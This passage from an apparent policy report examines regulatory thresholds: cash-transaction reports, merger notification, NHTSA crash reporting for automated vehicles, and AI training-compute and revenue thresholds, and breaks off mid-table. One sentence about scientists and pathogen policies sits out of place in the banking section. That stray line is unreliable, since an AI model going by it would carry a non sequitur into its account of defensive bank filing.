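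Supporters expect higher thresholds to encourage mergers among mid-sized banks, which could then compete better with the largest ones. Critics of consolidation largely agree that banks would merge, but they expect less competition, worse service and more damage when a bank fails.

The Fed can't change all the thresholds by itself. Only Congress can change the stress-test requirement for banks with $100 billion in assets or the general $250 billion threshold, because both are in the statute. Senator Katie Britt planned to introduce a bill to index bank thresholds, though the Senate Banking Committee had until then spent most of its time on cryptocurrency (Williams, 2026, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*).

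## Cash reports and merger filings as tests of mass notification

Inflation has eroded the US threshold for cash reports even more than the Fed's asset thresholds. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure the Treasury set in 1972 and has never changed. Congress, by contrast, sharply raised the threshold for notifying mergers in 2000. Both rules produce many filings about ordinary business, which officials search for the few cases that matter. The errors of both rules are unusually easy to measure, because the government records which cash reports investigators open, and the sudden rise in the merger threshold created something close to an experiment.

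### The duty to report cash

A bank, casino or money services business (such as a cheque casher) must file a currency transaction report if a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The form has 57 fields, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), and identifies the person making the transaction and the person or business that owns the money. The report, which does not allege wrongdoing, goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose database police and federal agents can search.

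Ten thousand dollars in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023. The number of cash reports rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. The table uses GAO's estimates to show how other thresholds would have changed the 2023 total.

| Threshold | Reports in fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|
| $10,000 (actual) | 20.9 million |
| $20,000 | About 7.3 million |
| About $73,000 (adjusted for inflation) | At most about 2.1 million |

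Inflation is one reason for the growth. Congress and the Treasury also extended the duty to more kinds of business, and software has become better at adding up one customer's transactions across branches and cash machines.

Banks can exempt some regular customers from cash reports, but they often find it cheaper to keep filing. Companies listed on the main stock exchanges qualify most easily. There are about 6,000 such companies, compared with nearly 11 million business customers named in the 2023 reports.

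### Structuring

A customer with $27,000 could deposit $9,000 on each of three days, and no single day's total would require a report. Splitting transactions to avoid the report is called structuring, and it is a federal crime even if the customer earned the money lawfully. A bank that suspects structuring must file a separate report. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 suspected instances a year between 2019 and 2023.

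Structuring is a form of bunching that can help the authorities. Officials at most of the law enforcement agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the cash reports and change their behaviour to avoid them, and many of these officials thought this made the criminals easier to catch by other means. But structuring also brings suspicion on people who merely dislike the form. Bankers told GAO that some customers cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones when asked for personal details.

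### How many cash reports anyone opens

Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports between fiscal years 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal in that period. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. In 2023 alone, agencies opened less than 3% of the 167 million reports through the portal and these systems combined.

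Whether a report was opened is an imperfect measure of its usefulness. An agent can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read the main details on the search page without opening a report. More than half of the reports that named over 50 parties were opened in 2023, probably because a long list of names matches more searches. But officials complained that such reports were hard to interpret.

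Still, the differences between groups of reports are informative:

| Group of reports | Fiscal years filed | Share opened in fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| From money services businesses | 2019–2023 | 9.8% |
| From casinos | 2019–2023 | 4.3% |
| From banks and credit unions | 2019–2023 | 2.7% |
| Over $50,000 | 2014–2023 | 3.4% |
| Under $50,000 | 2014–2023 | 2.2% |
| Involving restaurants or bars | 2014–2023 | 1.6% |
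| Involving petrol stations | 2014–2023 | 1.5% |

The amount of cash reported is a weak guide to whether investigators will want a report, and the type of business that filed it is a better one.

FinCEN's figures imply that a report costs about $3.40 to file, while several bankers put the cost at $10 to $81. Since 5.4% of reports are opened, the filing cost per opened report is about $63 at the lowest figure and $1,500 at the highest.

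### Law enforcement's case for the unopened reports

Investigators search the reports as an archive, and nobody can predict which ones will matter in a future case. An agent who begins investigating a suspect in 2026 may want to know about a deposit from 2019. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96% of agencies with direct access had used cash reports within the previous three years, and 47% searched them as standard practice in every investigation or prosecution. A search that finds nothing can also be useful, for example if a bank should have filed reports and did not.

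The argument is sound, but GAO's data suggest the archive gains value slowly. Agencies opened 5.7% of reports through the portal within three years of filing and 6.6% within five. For reports filed in 2014, the share had reached 7.6% by the end of fiscal year 2023.

A $20,000 threshold would cut filings by about two-thirds, but it would also remove more than half of the reports that investigators opened in 2023, because so many reports are for small amounts. GAO concluded that FinCEN could reduce the volume without compromising the reports' value to law enforcement. The criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, disagreed and warned of serious harm to its work. An estimated 76% of agencies also expected a higher threshold to hurt their ability to fight crime. How much it would hurt is less clear, since 64% said they could have worked about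 as efficiently with reports of suspicious activity instead.

The IRS has since defended the current threshold by citing a 98% conviction rate and average prison sentences of 42 months in its cases that used bank reports between fiscal years 2023 and 2025. These figures cover all reports under the Bank Secrecy Act, not just cash reports, and they don't measure how many of the cases would have failed without the reports. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting system, stresses that only 9.2% of IRS criminal investigations began with a cash report. That is not obviously a bad result for a mass filing duty, but it has to be weighed against some 20 million reports a year.

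### Suspicious-activity reports and defensive filing

A bank must also report transactions that it suspects involve a crime, generally if they are worth at least $5,000, or $2,000 in some circumstances. The dollar amount matters less here, because the bank first has to judge whether the transaction is suspicious. In Kaplow's terms, the cash report follows a rule and the suspicious-activity report is closer to a standard. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious-activity reports and 20.5 million cash reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

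Banks tend to file in doubtful cases to protect themselves. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a payment is criminal and that an examiner will later penalise the bank $1 million for not filing. Not filing then has an expected cost of $1,000. If a report costs $200 to prepare, the bank should file, even though it thinks the report is almost certainly needless. The law also protects the bank from lawsuits by the customer it reports. Testifying to a House committee for the banking industry, Court (2026) complained that vague expectations about when to file encourage over-reporting.

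Scientists have reasons to decide that their work falls outside the pathogen policies. Bankers are more inclined to report when in doubt, because an unnecessary report does the bank little harm, while failing to file a required one could do it a great deal. Much of the burden of the extra reports falls on government investigators, who have to find the useful ones among them.

Seven of the 13 banks and credit unions GAO interviewed would most like to replace cash reports with suspicious-activity reports. That would end most routine filing, but it would also leave investigators with no record of large cash transactions that no bank thought suspicious, and it might give banks another reason to file defensively.

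### Reform of the cash threshold in 2026

Two bills in Congress would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The Senate bill, introduced in October 2025, would also raise some thresholds for suspicious-activity reports, from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000 (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). The House Financial Services Committee voted 30 to 24 to approve the House bill in January 2026, according to the community bankers' association ICBA (2026), and sent it to the full House in March.

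A $30,000 threshold would eliminate more than 65% of the reports, even though it is less than half of what inflation since 1972 would justify. The adjustment every five years may matter more in the long run, because without it inflation would immediately start to lower the new threshold's real value.

The Treasury could raise the threshold itself, since it set the figure by regulation. In July 2026 FinCEN's director said senior officials might do so, although the bureau had left the idea out of a related rule proposal (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). The threshold appears to have remained at $10,000 in early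 December.

According to Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, FinCEN has lowered the threshold to $1,000 for certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico. GAO's figures give some support for concentrating on these businesses, whose reports investigators open most often, but they don't show that reports of $1,000 transactions would be equally useful.

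### Notifying mergers in advance

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait, usually 30 days, before closing. Without advance notice, the agencies might learn of a merger only after the companies had combined their staff and factories, when a court would find it hard to separate them.

The agencies can challenge a merger of any size, but the threshold affects which mergers they learn about in time to stop them. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) gives the usual argument for exempting small deals, which is that if they rarely threaten competition, the exemption saves money and time at little risk.

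In 2000 Congress raised the threshold for merger filings, effective in 2001. Notifications then fell by about 70%. The American Economic Association says the threshold rose from $10 million to $50 million in assets of the company being bought. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) gives the old figure as $15 million. The difference may arise because the old law applied several size tests at once.

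Congress also tied the threshold to the growth of the economy (Cernak 2021), and it is now about $134 million. Consumer prices have not quite doubled since 2001, so the exemption has also grown in real terms.

### What happened to the newly exempt mergers

The abrupt change allowed Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, to study what companies did once they no longer had to notify. Wollmann made two comparisons:

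1. Newly exempt mergers against larger ones, which companies had to notify both before and after 2001.
2. Mergers between competitors, defined as companies with the same main industry code, against other mergers. Mergers between competitors are more likely to reduce competition, so their owners had more to gain from avoiding scrutiny.

The second comparison helps to separate the effect of the law from changes in the economy. Suppose that, among deals of the newly exempt size, mergers between competitors rise from 100 to 120 a year while other mergers fall from 200 to 160. Had mergers between competitors followed the same trend as the others, they would have fallen to 80, so the exemption may account for the other 40. Checking the larger deals as well can rule out a general rise in mergers between competitors.

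Investigations of newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes essentially all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. The old duty to notify had therefore deterred companies from proposing some mergers, and a count of investigated deals would have missed this effect. A count of blocked mergers would be even more misleading because, as Wollmann notes in an appendix, companies usually restructure a challenged deal instead of abandoning it.

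Truth on the Market, a blog on law and economics, objects that the study does not show harm to competition. Two competitors may merge to cut costs, and their customers may benefit. The industry codes are also crude, because two quarries a thousand miles apart share a code but don't compete for the same customers.

Wollmann's later paper on dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of this objection. It found that exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, while notified ones did not. The exempt mergers increased concentration and worsened the quality of care, as measured by hospital admissions and deaths. This is strong evidence of false negatives, but it can't be applied to exempt mergers in general, because small dialysis deals are especially likely to do harm. Patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far, so even a small merger can leave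 a town with one provider.

### Buying a drug to stop its development

A company that already sells a drug has less to gain from a new competing drug than an outsider does, because some of the new drug's sales would replace its own. The company may therefore profit from buying the new drug's developer and ending the project. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looked for such purchases in the pharmaceutical industry.

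The paper found that acquired drug projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in development if they overlapped with the buyer's own products than if they did not. Two drugs overlapped if they treated the same kind of condition in the same way. The gap was larger where the buyer faced little competition or its patent was far from expiring.

From this they estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions". A simplified calculation gives a similar figure. If 23.4% of overlapping acquisitions were meant to end the project and the rest proceeded normally, development would fall by 23.4%. If a quarter of all acquisitions overlapped, about 5.9% of the total would be killer acquisitions.

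Cunningham and colleagues then examined deals close to the notification threshold, including those up to 10% below it, and found that killer acquisitions were disproportionately common just under the threshold. Buyers and sellers negotiate the price, so they can sometimes adjust a deal to avoid notification, much as DJI trimmed a drone to 249 grams.

*Killing Innovation*, an article on the antitrust implications, argues that the evidence doesn't establish harm to consumers and offers innocent explanations for the abandoned drugs. A buyer with two similar projects may keep the better one, or a whole class of drugs may turn out to have problems. These explanations could account for some of the gap in development, but they don't readily explain why the suspicious deals cluster just below the threshold.

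The consultancy Economists Incorporated objects that the definition of overlap does not match a market as antitrust law defines it. For example, two types of antidepressant can compete for the same patients although they work differently in the brain, and the definition would miss that competition. The error could therefore make the estimate too low as well as too high.

Notification might not have saved the drugs. The agencies would have had to predict, usually within 30 days, that the buyer would abandon a project that might have failed anyway.

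### Two thresholds that moved in opposite directions

Inflation cut the real value of the cash-reporting threshold by about 86% between 1972 and 2023, and the government collected millions of reports that nobody opened. Banks lobbied against this for years. Congress made the opposite error with mergers when it deliberately raised the reporting threshold, and the agencies stopped seeing deals they would probably have investigated. This error became apparent only when an economist reconstructed mergers that nobody had been required to report.

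Moving either threshold back would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, because the dollar amount is a poor guide to which filings are useful. Adding a second test could work better. Officials from three federal law enforcement agencies told GAO they would support exempting more low-risk cash businesses, such as well-established restaurants and petrol stations. For mergers, Congress could require a brief notice of smaller deals when the companies compete with each other. This would rely on the companies to report whether they compete, and those whose deals would harm competition most would have the strongest reason to deny it.

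## Automated vehicles, with crash reports as a trigger for investigation

A carmaker can usually put a new automated vehicle on the road without asking the federal government, whereas companies must report a large US merger before it closes. US law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no standard yet covers automated driving as such. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can force a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, so it tends to start examining a particular system after a crash. States can add their own requirements, and California requires a permit.

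### The Standing General Order

In June 2021 NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires the companies it names to report certain crashes. Jones Day's *Hands Off No More* (2021) put the number of companies at 108, and by 2026 it was 106. A new developer does not have to report under the order until NHTSA adds it to the list.

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require a human driver to keep watching the road.

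A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. Without that window, a company could leave out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

NHTSA has amended the order three times, but the first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive change. The table combines the one-day deadline described by the law firm Buchalter (2023) with the later rules in NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

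| Result of the crash | 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist involved | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days, and the person must have been struck |
| Air bag deployment | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days, automated driving only |
| Other property damage, automated driving only | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with a $1,000 threshold |

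Deadlines run from when the company learns of the crash. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline partly because its follow-up often began several days later and companies usually contacted it immediately about notable crashes anyway.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) still requires a company to report a crash with damage below the $1,000 threshold if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The new threshold therefore mostly exempts minor crashes in which somebody else hit the automated vehicle. A company that breaks the order faces a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

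NHTSA extended the order for three years and now plans to make it a permanent regulation. Some people had expected the new administration to repeal it in 2025, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

### From a crash report to a recall

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, went through the whole process in about a year:

1. On April 24, 2024, a Zoox test vehicle in Las Vegas braked hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist ran into the back. Zoox reported the crash the next day.
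2. On April 28 another motorcyclist hit a Zoox vehicle from behind in San Francisco.
3. In May NHTSA opened an investigation, citing the two reports, and asked Zoox for data about its braking.
4. From that data, NHTSA found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which injured somebody. The order had not required a report of one of the four.
5. Zoox finished updating its driverless fleet by November 7, 2024, and formally recalled the software on 258 vehicles in March 2025. NHTSA closed the investigation in April, according to Reuters' *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles*.

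NHTSA needed only two reports to open the investigation, and it then used its broader powers to find a collision that the trigger had missed. The 2025 amendment could make such a pattern harder to spot. Zoox would no longer have to report a car running into the back of its vehicle if the crash caused $900 of damage and no injury, airbag deployment or tow.

### Duplicates, scrapes and tow trucks

In the first ten months, companies reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems, according to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022). No injury was reported in 108 of them, and one report had led to a software recall.

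The number of reports has since grown considerably. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) started with 3,773 filings on automated driving up to August 2026. Jang then removed updates, duplicates, parking-lot crashes and cases where the system was not confirmed to be driving, which left 2,668 separate incidents.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did a similar exercise for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They reduced 1,692 records from 2021–2024 to 977 incidents, then excluded about a quarter of those, including one in which the arm of a parking gate struck a vehicle. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported 159 of the remaining 736 incidents to the police, or about 9% of the original records.

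By that standard most of the reports are false positives, but NHTSA is looking for defects, and a trivial crash can reveal one. In May 2024 it opened an investigation into Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, partly because Waymo's cars had been hitting gates and chains. A year later Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles. Duplicate reports are harder to justify. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both had to report each Cruise crash, and NHTSA concluded that such duplicates had "little investigative value". Since 2025, one report per crash has normally been enough.

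Tow-aways are also a poor measure of damage, because operators send a tow truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, although the automated vehicle was usually the one that was hit.

It is unclear how many reports lead to action. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) credits the Level 2 reports with informing "numerous" investigations but gives no figure. The share of reports that lead to action would be hard to interpret anyway, because one investigation can draw on dozens of reports. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking two hours and costing roughly $250. That is far more per report than a bank spends on a cash report, but the total of about $2.4 million a year is small for an industry of this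 size.

### Crashes without miles

The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles have driven, so the crash reports alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. Teoh and colleagues counted 10 potentially police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix in 2023 and 20 in 2024. But the cars' mileage rose from 6.5 million to 20.9 million, so the rate fell from 1.53 to 0.96 crashes per million miles.

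Across all the areas studied, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. The researchers could calculate this only because Waymo publishes its mileage, and the result cannot be extended to companies that release little or none. It is based on 64 crashes and on the researchers' judgment of what people would report.

Industry estimates are a weak substitute. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts Waymo's share of the crash reports at 68% and its share of US automated miles at about 49%. On these figures, Waymo has about 2.2 times as many reports per mile as the rest of the industry combined. But the two shares may cover different periods, and other companies may be reporting less fully.

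IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements. NHTSA declined in May 2026. It regards the order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage during an investigation. But mileage would help it decide what to investigate, since 20 crashes in 2 million miles are more worrying than 20 crashes in 20 million miles.

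### Why better telemetry means more reports

A company has to report only the crashes it knows about. Suppose two carmakers each sell cars with Level 2 systems, and each has 100 crashes serious enough to report. One maker's cars send it a signal whenever an airbag goes off, so it reports all 100. The other relies on customers' complaints, hears about only 20 and reports those. The first company's cars appear to crash five times as often, although the two companies' cars are equally safe.

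Tesla, whose cars send back a lot of data, accounted for 273 of the 392 Level 2 crashes in NHTSA's first release. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against comparing companies because some collect more data than others. It also says that a company need not take extra steps to gather details it lacks. A carmaker worried about its reputation thus has some reason not to collect crash data. This problem is smaller for robotaxis, because their operators own the cars and monitor them constantly.

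### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise told the authorities about the crash the next day, so the trigger worked. But its first written report to NHTSA and its ten-day update both left out the dragging, although Cruise staff already knew about it. Cruise also met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits. The DMV said that Cruise showed it a video ending with the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video.

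| Authority | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting duties | September 2024 |
| US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine for a false report | November 2024 |

The DMV acted within 22 days because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The agency found the cars unsafe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. NHTSA, which had no permit to withdraw, opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, and in November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles.

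The fines were small, and NHTSA's was about 1% of the order's current maximum. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped driverless service nationwide within days, and General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Cost and competition also contributed to that decision.

A regulator that relies on a company's own account can receive a report on time and still misjudge how serious the crash was. Even honest companies leave facts out of their narratives. Jang found that the narrative never mentioned the police in 237 of 512 crashes where the form listed a police agency. That fact was available elsewhere on the form, but the form had no box for whether a car had moved again after hitting someone.

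In 2026, some commenters on the order wanted the crash reports independently verified. NHTSA answered that verifying reports first would delay them, and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. Those comparisons work best for crashes that attract attention, as the one in San Francisco did.

### Late reports from Tesla

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had filed many crash reports several months late. The order required reports within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A late report can do nearly as much harm as a missing one, because regulators can't see a pattern of similar crashes while more cars run the same software.

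Some companies report crashes sooner than they have to. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it contacted NHTSA the same day, and NHTSA opened an investigation within a week. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, also opened an investigation.

### The case for waiting for crashes

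An incident-based trigger lets a regulator act on evidence instead of predictions. NHTSA looked into whether Zoox's software braked too hard after two motorcyclists were injured. Companies whose vehicles rarely crash file few reports and don't have to wait for approval. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's safety work.

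Waiting for approval can also lead to more deaths if the new technology is safer. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes over a distance in which, at the human crash rate, they would have had about 200. A rule that kept those cars off the road until regulators were satisfied might have led to more crashes. But nobody could have known that in advance, and the same rule might have stopped a company with less safe cars.

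### The case against

Crash reports usually trigger an investigation only after someone has been hurt. In 2018, three years before the crash-reporting order existed, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Software makes this problem worse because a single faulty update can put the same flaw in every car in a fleet, but it also makes the remedy faster because another update can remove the flaw.

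Rare disasters may come without warning. People die on US roads about once every 80 million miles driven. An automated fleet with twice that death rate would still have a 37% chance of covering its first 40 million miles without a death. Minor crashes help predict fatal ones only if they have the same causes.

A crash trigger also misses harm that involves no crash. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a news report showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. Nobody was hit, so the order required no report, but Waymo recalled its software that December. The US Department of Transportation has separately told developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

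### Reporting near misses

Regulators could address these objections by making near misses reportable. US aviation has collected confidential reports of them since 1976, although commercial drone pilots don't have to file any. Automated vehicles record their own movements, so a company could automatically flag every time a vehicle braked hard or a pedestrian came within a set distance. NHTSA used this kind of data to find the extra Zoox collision.

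A 2025 crash suggests what such reports could reveal. An electric scooter hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco, and the rider fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider. This was close to a repeat of the Cruise crash, and Zoox updated its software within a week. Zoox had to file a report only because the scooter had hit the robotaxi, so the same dangerous movement could have gone unreported if the rider had fallen without touching the car.

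NHTSA rejected near-miss reporting in May 2026 because of the burden on companies. A near miss would also need to be defined carefully. If braking above a certain force triggered a report, a developer could avoid reports by making its cars brake more gently, which would sometimes be more dangerous. Companies could send monthly totals instead of individual reports. This would cost less and make less depend on any single case, but the totals would be of little use without mileage.

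Regulators also can't learn from near misses about a situation that no car has yet encountered, so they need tests for that. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, a July 2026 article in Claims Journal, reports that the administration is drafting requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, includes a plan to identify driving skills that NHTSA could assess with repeatable tests. The plan is at an early stage and would begin by asking the public how to measure those skills.

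## Training-compute and revenue thresholds for AI models

The main laws on advanced AI models can apply before a developer finishes training a model, whereas NHTSA usually starts examining an automated driving system after a crash. These laws rely on a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and some US states add a threshold for the developer's revenue. A developer can work out both numbers in advance, although neither measures danger.

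### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number it can do per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second. Running at full speed for a week, it would do about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A developer can calculate its training compute from the number of chips it used, their speed, how long they ran and how fully they were used.

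Outsiders rarely know those figures. For a language model, they can use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

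Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's of 10²⁶. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same text, less than half the EU threshold.

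The formula covers pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower data and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. California's definition counts these later stages, as does a recital of the EU's AI Act, which also counts the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because developers and their customers may fine-tune a model many times and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to total training compute. That advice is now outdated because developers rely much more on reinforcement learning than they did then.

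### Where governments set the thresholds

| Law | Compute threshold | Other test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10²³ | None | In force |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" duties | 10²⁵ | The Commission can designate smaller models | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
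| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue | Signed in December 2025 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing to the Commission, which decides, that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The EU can therefore correct the threshold when it wrongly includes a model or leaves one out, but it must do so one model at a time, and each correction takes work, as the US council that designated insurers found.

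President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models above 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, including planned ones, and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed the threshold, xAI's Grok 3, came out the following month.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost at least $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, he warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded a lighter law, SB 53.

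Despite the governor's warning, SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a model above that threshold, or has started training one and intends to exceed it. According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and report safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state assessments of those risks.

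New York's legislators first drafted a cost test like SB 1047's, then adopted California's thresholds. Illinois has also enacted SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS notes that SB 315 goes further by requiring outside evaluation.

### What the revenue threshold adds

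The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies the cost of compliance. A company's revenue has no direct connection with what its models can do. An early version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents, according to a committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025).

The test counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary. It also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which causes a delay like the one that helped Silicon Valley Bank grow before stricter rules applied. A start-up that earns $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not count as large until January 2028, however capable its models are.

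A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could stay below the revenue threshold for years. California's legislators anticipated this problem. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might require another law.

### The case for compute as a first filter

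Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the best available trigger for oversight. Researchers had found regular relationships, called "scaling laws", in which more compute made models better at predicting text, which tended to make them more capable. More compute also cost more, so a high threshold exempted small developers. A developer could estimate compute before training, and a cloud provider could check the figure without seeing how the model worked.

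They also thought the threshold would be hard to evade. With the same algorithms, a developer that cuts compute to stay below it gets a weaker model, much as a drone trimmed to 249 grams is less dangerous when it falls.

They recommended using compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should determine which safeguards it needs. They accepted that governments might impose some precautions immediately, but wanted any that proved unnecessary to be removable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still treats compute as an initial metric and notes that it doesn't account for better data or better model designs.

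Most of the duties in SB 53 fit this advice, because they require developers to disclose information but not to get permission before releasing a model. For a law designed mainly to gather information, missing a model the state wanted to know about is a more serious error than giving a developer some unnecessary paperwork.

### Three ways to get more capability from less training

Better algorithms can keep capable models under a fixed threshold, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicted. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ about four and a half years later. If efficiency doubled every eight months, the same tenfold drop would take a little over two years. Heim and Koessler knew about this trend but expected it to weaken the threshold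 gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust.

A second way is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on text generated by a large "teacher" and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability. Whether the student crosses a threshold depends on what the developer has to count. Suppose that training the student takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, generating the text takes 4 × 10²⁴, and training the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶. The student's total is then 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only its own training counts, 1.2 × 10²⁵ if generating the text also counts, and about 2.1 × 10²⁶ if the teacher's training counts as well.

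| What the developer counts | Total | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
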